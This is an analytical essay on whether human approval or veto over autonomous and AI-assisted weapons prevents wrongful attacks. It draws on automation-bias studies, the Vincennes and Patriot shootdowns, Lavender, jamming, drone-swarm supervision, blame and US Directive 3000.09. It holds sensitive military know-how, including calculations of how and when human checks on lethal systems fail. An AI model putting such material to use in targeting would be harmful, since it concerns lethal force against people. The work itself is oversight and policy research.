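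The same independence that helps people resist a machine's mistakes may also lead them to ignore it when it could correct theirs. In one set of clear clips with wrong labels, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a figure in military clothing produced a rifle, but only 32% when the object was an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve the cadets' decisions, and the cadets remained confident when they were wrong.

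The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system. It included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many bystanders might die. More detailed information removed the difference, and the team found no automation bias.

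This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But people who are generally reluctant to trust software may still be unable to tell its good proposals from its bad ones. A short experiment also cannot reproduce months of war in which an officer has seen the software be right hundreds of times. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

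Advice can also influence the moral part of the decision. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose between soldiers' and civilians' lives in an imaginary scenario. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48% changed their answer. Of these, 93% changed it again after advice to protect civilians. The robot and the human had almost the same effect. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answer because the researchers asked again. But the result suggests a person's judgement of proportionality may not be independent of the machine either.

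### When the machine shows its doubt

A machine could help the approver by displaying how confident it is. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, had mixed results. Low confidence made clinicians agree with the AI less and take longer, as a designer would hope, but high confidence slightly reduced their performance, probably because they relied on the AI too much.

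The displayed confidence has to be well calibrated, but calibration is not enough. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores changed how often people accepted the AI's advice but did not improve their decisions. The cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for the people.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI had passed to humans because its confidence was low. The AI had answered 76 of them wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped considerably on the questions it had got right but did not meaningfully help on the rest, where people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. People who worked on parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern.

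A weapon that refers doubtful targets to an operator would therefore send him the cases in which he is most likely to need other evidence. If he has only the same blurred image, a warning on the display can make him more careful but won't help him identify the object. The law then requires him to refuse the attack if the target may be a civilian. Having the operator examine the image before he sees the machine's answer might also help, though this takes time.

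### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might, and the captain gave permission to fire.

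Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They present this as a case of harmful algorithm aversion. But the crew believed they were reporting what their instruments showed, so they may have misread the system rather than distrusted it. They were already in a battle and expecting an attack, and the airliner was destroyed only about seven minutes after take-off.

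The Patriot operator who approved the shot at a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake and trusted the system too much. Teaching crews to trust their systems more might have saved the airliner the Vincennes shot down, but it would have made the Patriot error more likely. The Vincennes also shows that human approval can add errors, which the formula for expected wrongful attacks leaves out. A human check reduces the number of wrongful attacks only if it stops more of them than it causes.

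### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military was relying heavily on an AI system called Lavender to choose people to attack in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender gives each Palestinian a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. Staff reportedly approved the system's recommendations after about 20 seconds.

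The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It called the reported figures "baseless in fact", according to The Cove. JUSTICE adds that under Israeli rules only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The military's procedures include steps to confirm that a target is military and to limit harm to civilians. NZ Herald describes an analyst vetting each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the list of targets.

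Almost every number is disputed. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed them all in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the disputed 10% error rate is correct, 3,700 of them were marked by mistake.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviews took only seconds was probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they write that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, giving reviewers more time would not have solved the problem, because the reviewers would have been correctly applying a rule that allowed many mistakes. The commanders who set the rule would be mainly responsible. Both explanations could be partly true.

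Officers could have reviewed a name in 20 seconds and still followed every step of a written procedure. The procedure is therefore not enough to refute the criticism unless the military also shows how long the steps took, what evidence the reviewers saw and how often they rejected a name. The Cove similarly argues that even if the Israeli account is correct, outsiders cannot verify it without better documentation.

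### The 2026 war with Iran

Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that during the war in Iran the Maven system gave senior American commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an American corps using Maven with twenty people had matched a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

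Most of those two thousand people were probably not there to check targets, but some would have noticed mistakes while doing other work. A staff of twenty has fewer chances to catch them. A small staff may still check well if the software does the routine work and leaves them time for the difficult cases. The reported totals do not show whether this happened in Iran, because they do not include how long people spent on each target or how many proposals they rejected.

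Jungherr and colleagues note that reports of civilian casualties increased concern about the role of AI. One reported strike, on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, killed more than 150 people, most of them girls. Some reports suggested that out-of-date satellite images had led the military to mistake the school for a base and that AI might have played a part. The Pentagon said it was investigating. These reports do not establish that AI caused the deaths. If out-of-date images caused the mistake, an officer who approved the strike using the same images would have had little chance of noticing it, whether or not AI had proposed the strike.

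### More proposals, weaker checks

Suppose that an operator reviews 20 proposals an hour, spending three minutes on each, and catches 60% of the errors. The army then buys faster software, and the operator has to review 180 an hour. That leaves 20 seconds for each, and the operator now catches only 10% of the errors. In both cases, 5% of the proposals are wrong. Over a ten-hour shift, the formula gives:

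E = 200 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 4

E = 1,800 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.1) = 81

The same person still approves every attack. The number of proposals has risen ninefold, but wrongful attacks have risen more than twentyfold.

If the army hired nine operators and let each work at the slower pace, there would be 36 wrongful attacks. That is far fewer than 81 but still nine times the original number, because careful checking does not offset the increase in attacks. With one hurried operator, the number would return to 4 only if the software's error rate fell to about 0.25% of its proposals, a twentieth of the earlier rate.

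Better software may weaken the check. Suppose the pace stays at 20 proposals an hour and the software's error rate halves to 2.5%. If the operator comes to trust the software and catches only 10% of its errors, 4.5 wrongful attacks will go ahead per shift instead of 4. An army could test for this by adding proposals it knows to be false to the queue and counting how many the operator rejects.

Some jobs make slow checking almost impossible. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones while flying. If a drone quickly sends a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that one is a civilian aircraft.

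### Why jamming pushes armies to drop approval

An operator who must approve a drone's target during the flight usually needs a radio link to receive pictures from the drone and send the decision to it. Jamming drowns these signals in noise. A drone that has lost its link can abandon the attack, continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, or choose one itself.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 70 before their operators can approve a target. If every attack needs approval, at most 30 drones can attack. If the drones could choose their own targets, all 100 could attack. To match that while requiring approval, the army would need to launch about 333 drones at the same rate of jamming. Requiring approval also makes jamming more valuable to the enemy, because breaking the link is enough to stop the attack.

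This pressure can lead an army to remove its operators even if it thinks they are much more careful than its software, because the alternative is to lose most of its drones. Russia's later V2U drones had no means of communication, so an operator could not have approved their attacks once they were in flight.

Technical measures can help an operator keep approving attacks despite radio jamming. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, but the cable limits their range and can break. Better radios also help until the enemy builds better jammers. These measures make approval possible in more attacks, but not in long-range attacks by large numbers of cheap drones, where the incentive to remove human approval is strongest.

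### Is approval before launch enough?

A common reply is that a person can approve the attack before the drone takes off. Armies have always done this with artillery shells and many missiles. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* observes that even the most autonomous military systems mostly work in teams with people.

Early approval can also be better than late approval. A commander who decides the day before can consult a lawyer, compare several sources and send another drone to look. He is more likely to have the time and independent evidence a good decision requires than an operator with 20 seconds and poor video.

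A human's approval can become outdated if the facts change during the flight. Suppose that each minute there is a 1% chance that something will make the attack unlawful, such as a bus stopping beside the target. The chance that the approval is out of date is then about 3% after a three-minute flight and 45% after an hour. If the target is a bomber parked on a military airfield, the chance per minute might be so small that an hour would hardly matter.

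It also matters whether the person approved a particular target or only a type of target within an area. If the sensors lose the target during the flight, approval of a particular target can turn into approval of a type, as with the scattered tanks.

Approval before launch is therefore enough for a short flight to a fixed military target, provided that the weapon will attack only that target, but it isn't enough for a long search over a town. An army could reduce the problem by making the approval expire after a set time, so that the drone would have to get a new one or abort. Under heavy jamming the drone would often have to abort, and commanders would have to accept that.

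### The risks that remain

Approval works best against isolated mistakes that a person can recognise, such as a tractor that software has labelled a tank. It can also slow an exchange of fire between two states, because each side's weapons must wait for somebody to decide. And it makes one person answerable, although an operator who had 20 seconds and no other evidence should share the blame with the officers who set that pace.

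Requiring a human to approve each attack does much less to prevent errors that the person and the machine share than errors that only the machine would make, and it does not stop a commander who wants to commit a crime.

The person also sees only what the software proposes. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts a commander who overvalues the machine's recommendation with one whose choices the software has already narrowed. The first commander can still pick a better option from the screen, but the second never sees the better options, however carefully he reviews the remaining targets. For example, if the software leaves out the option of waiting for a truck to leave a village, the commander may approve the least harmful of several attacks without realising that he could have avoided the harm.

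Even if officers never approved an unlawful attack, their approval would not limit the number of lawful ones. Shereshevsky thinks this may be the greater danger. The law permits armies to attack military targets but does not oblige them to attack every one, and in the past they often lacked the staff to find them all. He compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If each attack killed one bystander, and the officers correctly judged every death proportionate, about 18,000 bystanders would die in a year instead of 100.

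Shereshevsky and a colleague suggest that the law could presume a strike illegal if AI helped to select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed limit. Shereshevsky acknowledges that an enemy might respond by putting more of its soldiers among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies that hate each other would destroy much less without AI. An officer who approves each attack cannot answer that question, because he judges attacks one at a time and somebody else decides how many there will be.

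## A human who supervises and can stop the attack

A supervisor with a veto must act to stop an attack, whereas an officer whose approval is required can prevent one by doing nothing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Patriot air-defence system can work either way. In semi-automatic mode it does not fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

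Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrongful. The person in charge responds in time to 70% of each kind and judges those perfectly. If every attack needs approval, those that get no response don't happen, so the person prevents all 20 wrongful attacks but also loses 294 lawful ones. If the person has only a veto, attacks that get no response go ahead, so all 980 lawful attacks happen, but so do 6 wrongful ones that kill people.

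### Twenty seconds to stop a drone

For a veto to work, a signal has to reach the supervisor, who has to notice it, understand what the weapon is about to do and decide whether to stop it. The stop command then has to reach the weapon and take effect.

Suppose a drone confirms its target at 600 metres and closes at 30 metres a second, which leaves the supervisor 20 seconds to stop it. The signal takes 1 second, noticing it takes 5, assessing the target and deciding takes 10, and stopping the drone takes 1. These steps take 17 seconds in total, so the supervisor can stop the drone about 90 metres short of the target.

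Suppose a second drone attacks something else at the same moment. Its signal also arrives after one second, but the supervisor is busy with the first drone until the sixteenth. Noticing and assessing the second drone takes another 15 seconds, and stopping it takes 1. The supervisor therefore finishes at 32 seconds, 12 seconds after the drone hit its target.

With these figures, stopping *n* drones one after another takes 2 + 15*n* seconds. Ten drones would take 152 seconds, so they would have to confirm their targets more than 4.5 kilometres away. If they confirm at 600 metres, the supervisor can examine only one of the ten, and will catch about a tenth of the errors however good his judgement is.

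With a single button for all the drones, the supervisor could stop any number of them within 17 seconds. But he would have to call off nine possibly lawful attacks because one looked wrong, and in a battle he might hesitate. The drones could also circle after confirming their targets. Fifteen extra seconds would give him time to stop two, but would also give the targets time to move or shoot back.

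These numbers are invented, and a well-trained supervisor might be much faster. But extra time helps only if the supervisor can use it to learn something. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

### Two allied aircraft

The first Patriot shootdown of the war killed the two men aboard a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) dates it to 22 March (23 March local time), though some other accounts give 24 March.

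Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent, and the Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's equipment for replying had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have displayed the fault.

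The crew launched a missile in what they took to be self-defence. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew also knew little about the airspace around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded one of the sets of codes for challenging friendly aircraft. The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous operation" as a contributory factor, meaning that the crew was working apart from headquarters, not that a machine was firing by itself. A human formally approved the attack, but nothing the crew could see gave them a reason to refuse.

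Commanders then wanted a second check before any further shot. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, when interference made the system report a missile that did not exist, an officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched to its own seeker, found an American F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

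Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different account. It concluded that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The operators became "increasingly confident" with each matching report. Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of its Patriot crews, better explains why someone might have ordered a launch without intending to. In both accounts, the people who could have stopped the missile did not realise that anything was wrong. In Hawley's account, the precaution that commanders added after the first accident helped cause the second, because it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

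The automation had worked well against the targets it was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and probably stopped every one. But friendly flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board thought the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

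The Air Force reacted faster, and after the second shootdown it barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask first, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

The Army later added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It did not make training much longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews testing new software still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. In Britain, the inquiry's reviewing officer recommended a cockpit warning for every failure of the identification equipment and a check with a controller after every take-off. Those changes may do more good than improving the crew's ability to veto an attack, because a correct identification reply from the Tornado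 would have prevented this one even if the Patriot crew had noticed nothing.

### Defences against missiles

Militaries have accepted very limited supervision of Phalanx, the gun that defends warships, and of Iron Dome, Israel's system for intercepting rockets. Iron Dome identifies objects by radar and uses their speed and direction to decide whether to fire. A person may be able to intervene in either system, but *Warfare* lists both among weapons that militaries use where human oversight is impossible or impractical. If a ship first detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds to act. The supervisor in the drone example had the same amount of time, but the ship's crew may themselves be killed if they hesitate.

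Relying on a human veto is reasonable for a warship's missile defences because people have already made most of the decision. They choose when to switch the weapon on, what part of the sky it covers and how fast an object must be moving before the weapon fires. Few harmless things fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. These limits on targets and area provide most of the safety, and the veto adds a little.

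Although Hawley criticizes Patriot, he supports a high level of automation against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles. He warns that operators can supervise too closely, by distrusting the machine and interrupting it when they should let it act. In such an attack, a supervisor who stops half the shots may do more harm than one who isn't paying attention.

Patriot shows how easily a military can apply this reasoning where it doesn't hold. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army put similar logic into a weapon for lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft. In 1984 the Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode. It came to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, although experts still dispute how many Scuds the Patriots stopped.

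Aircraft carry people, so it is also misleading to say that air defences attack only objects. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on the operators of these systems, examines three airliners that air-defence missiles shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

People also fire on their own side when automation may have played little part. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one. Navy investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights, and found that the captain had "low situational awareness", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot had to eject in December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Neither account lists automation as a cause, so a military that switched it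 off would still need better ways to recognise its own aircraft.

### Attention over a long watch

After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem by having people watch a simulated radar display for rare signals. Within the first half-hour, they began to miss markedly more. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that many later experiments have repeated the finding and that a review of 75 years of research confirmed it. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, the decline usually starts within 15 minutes and can start after 8 if the task is demanding.

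Most of these are laboratory tasks in which nobody gets hurt, and a soldier who expects an attack has more reason to concentrate. But high stakes do not solve the problem. Air traffic controllers also know that lives depend on them, and *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, lists slower responses among the lapses they make when automation does the routine work.

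An army could change supervisors every 20 minutes, but that means 72 handovers a day, and each new supervisor has to work out what is going on. It could also build a more reliable weapon, but this makes the supervisor's job harder. If the weapon makes one mistake in 10,000 attacks and the supervisor watches ten attacks a day, he will wait nearly three years on average for the first mistake. By then he will have seen the machine be right thousands of times. Such reliability encourages automation bias, as *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes, and under a veto the attack goes ahead unless the biased supervisor acts to stop it.

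The best remedy is probably practice with difficult cases. Hawley wants crews to train on problems that teach them when to trust the system and when not to. He thinks the Army's older training relied too much on rote drills, which left crews as bad as the software at handling unusual situations. Practice might shorten the ten seconds a supervisor needs to understand an alarm, but it will not keep anyone alert for six hours.

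### How many drones one person can supervise

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied this question in field exercises that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in mock towns. The final exercise involved more than 100 vehicles, which the commander did not drive individually. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander chose a "play" and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football.

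The researchers monitored the commanders' workload and asked them every ten minutes how stressed or tired they felt. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders completed their missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the same programme tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

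This is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that one person can catch a wrong target, because a commander can complete a mission without noticing what every vehicle did. A supervisor who is overloaded for a few minutes can still finish searching a town by evening, but could easily miss a wrong target if a drone allows only 20 seconds to stop the attack, especially since overload is most likely when many things are happening at once.

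If a supervisor divides an hour equally among 100 vehicles, each gets 36 seconds. If each check takes 15 seconds, he needs 25 minutes to check them all once. A drone that picks a wrong target just after he checks it will have attacked long before he checks it again.

Recent trials with armed drones have been smaller. In January 2026 an American defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that a single operator at Camp Blanding had commanded three types of armed drone, which struck their targets almost simultaneously. Near-simultaneous strikes are useful because the enemy has no time to deal with them one by one, but this also makes them hard for the operator to supervise. If the operator had chosen the targets beforehand, he may not have needed to supervise each strike.

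*AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (Australian Department of Defence, June 2026) describes a trial on Salisbury Plain in England in which drone swarms programmed by American, British and Australian soldiers picked out targets in woodland by themselves. The trial shows that militaries are developing such swarms, but it does not show how many mistakes a supervisor would catch.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that today's "swarms" are one operator with several drones, and that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. A person can probably supervise a handful of drones if they attack in turn, but militaries want swarms largely so that drones can attack simultaneously.

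A better display would help the supervisor choose what to look at, but it might also give him false confidence. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with swarms, warns that a constant flow of information can inflate an operator's "illusion of control". Watching all 100 drones move on a map in real time may feel like supervision even if he has no time to examine any of their targets.

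### When the link fails

A supervisor can stop a weapon only while the communication link between them works. When jamming or a hill breaks the link, a weapon with a human on the loop becomes one with a human out of the loop. The weapon may not detect the change, because it also receives no signal when the link works and the supervisor sees no reason to intervene.

Engineers can design the drone to detect when it has lost contact with its supervisor. The control station can send a short signal every second, and the drone can treat the link as lost if it misses three in a row. A drone flying at 30 metres a second will travel 90 metres in that time. The signal also needs encryption, or an enemy could fake it and keep the drone attacking after its real supervisor had lost contact.

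The designers must then decide whether a drone that has lost its link should stop or continue. Suppose 100 drones choose their own targets, 5% of their choices are wrong, and supervisors stop 60% of the errors when the link works. Jamming breaks the link to 70 drones. If those 70 stop, the other 30 will make 0.6 wrongful attacks on average. If the 70 continue, the average total rises to 4.1. Letting them continue keeps more than three times as many drones in operation but leads to almost seven times as many wrongful attacks.

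Stopping an attack is not always simple, because a drone that breaks off 90 metres from a crowded street is still carrying explosives. It could circle until its battery runs low, fly to a spot that planners chose in advance, or disarm its warhead and crash. A missile in its final dive may not have time to do any of these.

If a ship's gun loses contact with its crew, it is usually better for it to keep operating. A cable connects the gun to the crew, so jamming will rarely break the link, and a gun that stopped whenever a wire failed would leave the ship undefended. A loitering munition over a town should stop if it loses contact, because the army loses only a drone and a chance to hit the target, while a mistake could kill people who never threatened anyone.

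The American rules on autonomous weapons come close to this. The Congressional Research Service explains that a weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and must otherwise stop or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it must stop when it reaches a limit, but under this rule it may keep attacking until then. If the commander allowed it an hour over the town and it lost contact after five minutes, it could attack for another fifty-five without breaking the rule.

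A supervisor who still controls the weapon can also fail because a data link is broken. The Patriot crew could have held back their missile, but without a data link to headquarters they lacked the wider information that might have identified the Tornado.

### A weapon that reports its own doubt

A weapon with a competence self-model could help its supervisor choose which attacks to check. Suppose 100 drones attack over an afternoon, five of them have chosen wrong targets, and the supervisor has time to examine ten. If he picks ten at random, he will catch 0.5 errors on average. If the drones flag the ten attacks with the lowest confidence scores, and these include three of the errors, he can stop all three, which is six times as many with no extra staff.

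However, if two drones flag uncertainty at the same moment, they still need 32 seconds of the supervisor's attention, and he still has only 20. A drone could solve this by attacking unless vetoed when it was confident, and requiring approval when it was not. The uncertain attacks would then not go ahead if an overworked supervisor didn't respond or the link failed.

The supervisor is less likely than before to catch the other two errors in the example. The drones did not flag those attacks as uncertain, and a supervisor who has learned that unflagged attacks are usually fine will stop checking them. A convincing decoy would cause this kind of error.

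The Patriot shootdowns were mostly of this kind. The Tornado met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so a system that checked only how well the object matched its criteria would not have flagged it. In the second case, several stations gave the same wrong result.

A self-model that covered the system's own equipment might have helped in the Tornado case. The computer treated the lack of a reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile, but the battery had not loaded one set of codes, so it could not send every type of query that allied aircraft could answer. A Patriot that represented this gap could have warned its crew that a missing reply was weaker evidence than usual. It would not have detected the fault in the Tornado, but the warning might have led the crew to wait, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. Designers should therefore have a weapon report which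 checks it could not make, as well as its confidence level.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the blame when a complicated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. On this view, a supervisor who cannot really stop an attack is still useful as someone who can take responsibility for it.

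*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats Elish's account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. She argued that the crash resulted mainly from how the pilots and the automation interacted. But by the standards of its certification, the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so only the pilots were left to blame. The paper adds that companies can use the phrase "human in the loop" to shift liability to their users. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) gives a military example, the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military punished some of the personnel involved, but nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems that had led to the attack.

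The Patriot cases fit the charge less well. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer whose order launched the missile at the F/A-18, because he had not aborted it in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command later decided against any discipline, although its investigation found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The dead F/A-18 pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold "these young men" responsible.

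So the Army did not punish its operators. But the published findings also mention no penalty for those who set the overly broad criteria or designed the training, though they deserved more of the blame than the operators did.

Hawley writes that for about 20 years American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined, and that officials would say they had met the requirement if there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A supervisor like that satisfies a rule without making anyone safer and is easy to blame afterwards, whether or not anybody planned it. These cases do not prove that militaries keep supervisors in order to blame them.

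*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) asks whether the job demanded too much of the operator or gave him conflicting duties. Blaming him is unfair if it did, but otherwise he may deserve the blame, and calling him a crumple zone would be an excuse. Another reply is that somebody chose to switch the weapon on, which is less useful because that person is often not the supervisor.

Investigators can use the time budget to decide who is at fault. If a supervisor had one drone to watch and 20 seconds to do 17 seconds of work, but was looking at his phone, he is at fault. If he had two drones, he needed 32 seconds, more than the 20 he had, and whoever gave him the second drone is at fault. An army could measure these times in exercises before it used the weapon and keep the results, so that a court would not have to rely on the memory of the person with the most to lose.

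Supervisors may suffer psychologically after failing to stop an attack, even if nobody blames them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* rejects the common assumption that distance protects operators, because drone crews may watch up close the people they harm and have no way to help them. Supervisors with a veto have an extra reason for guilt, since they will know they could have stopped the attack, even if they could not have known in time that they should.

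## What governments require and what the requirements leave out

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that there is no such requirement and that his office left the phrase out deliberately.

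The text supports Horowitz. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapon systems, which would be unnecessary if an operator had to select every target. The official's statement is true only if "the loop" means the whole operation, in which some commander always authorises force and sends the weapon. In that sense a human is in the loop even when a Harpy selects which radar to attack, so the phrase doesn't specify what the human does. Horowitz suggests dropping it, except perhaps for nuclear weapons, where a 2022 policy review includes a commitment to keep a human in the loop.

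### What the directive requires

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Horowitz takes the phrase to mean that a person makes an informed decision before the weapon uses force. In one of his examples, a commander authorises an attack and an operator fires a missile into an area where radios do not work. The missile then finds its own target with computer vision, and nobody can call it back. By his account, both the commander and operator have exercised judgment.

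On this reading, people may make all their decisions before launch, so the quality of those decisions is limited by how well they know what the weapon will do. Horowitz finds an autonomous tank harder to justify than an aircraft that hunts enemy bombers, because the tank would meet more varied situations and targets.

The directive therefore relies heavily on testing. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. They must look for unexpected behaviour, test the software again after changes and confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Once the weapon is in service, its owners must watch for changes in its surroundings that require more tests. They must also train operators in the weapon's limits and give them a display they can understand. Lawyers must review the weapon as well.

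The directive sets no maximum error rate. It has a senior official oversee work on minimum thresholds for reliability, but it contains none itself. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some allowance for risk is unavoidable, because any weapon that fires carries some risk. But one official might accept a weapon that errs in 1% of its attacks while another insisted on 0.01%, and both could say they had followed the directive.

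Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist of rules that every weapon must already meet. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research or prototypes.

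A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved, but the criteria do not include the number of weapons. Suppose officials approve a drone that errs in 1% of its attacks and expect 100 attacks a year. They have accepted about one wrongful attack a year. If the military then buys enough drones for 10,000 attacks a year, it can expect about 100 wrongful attacks a year under the same approval.

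### Exemptions and waivers

The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, though they still need testing. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not people. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that act on objects without lethal or physical force.

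The exemption for defending crews makes sense for the Phalanx, which has seconds to respond and few harmless objects in its line of fire. But it also seems to cover a Patriot battery guarding a base, and Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. A crewed aircraft presumably still counts as an object under this rule.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is harder to defend. No crew will die if the weapon holds fire, and the text does not limit this exemption to sudden or massed attacks. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat in a disputed strait could therefore enter service without senior review, even though a mistaken shot might start a fight between two states.

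The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons. It covers software that recommends targets to an officer only if that software counts as part of a weapon. The directive requires rigorous tests of any AI inside a weapon, so NOTUS overstates the gap when it reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

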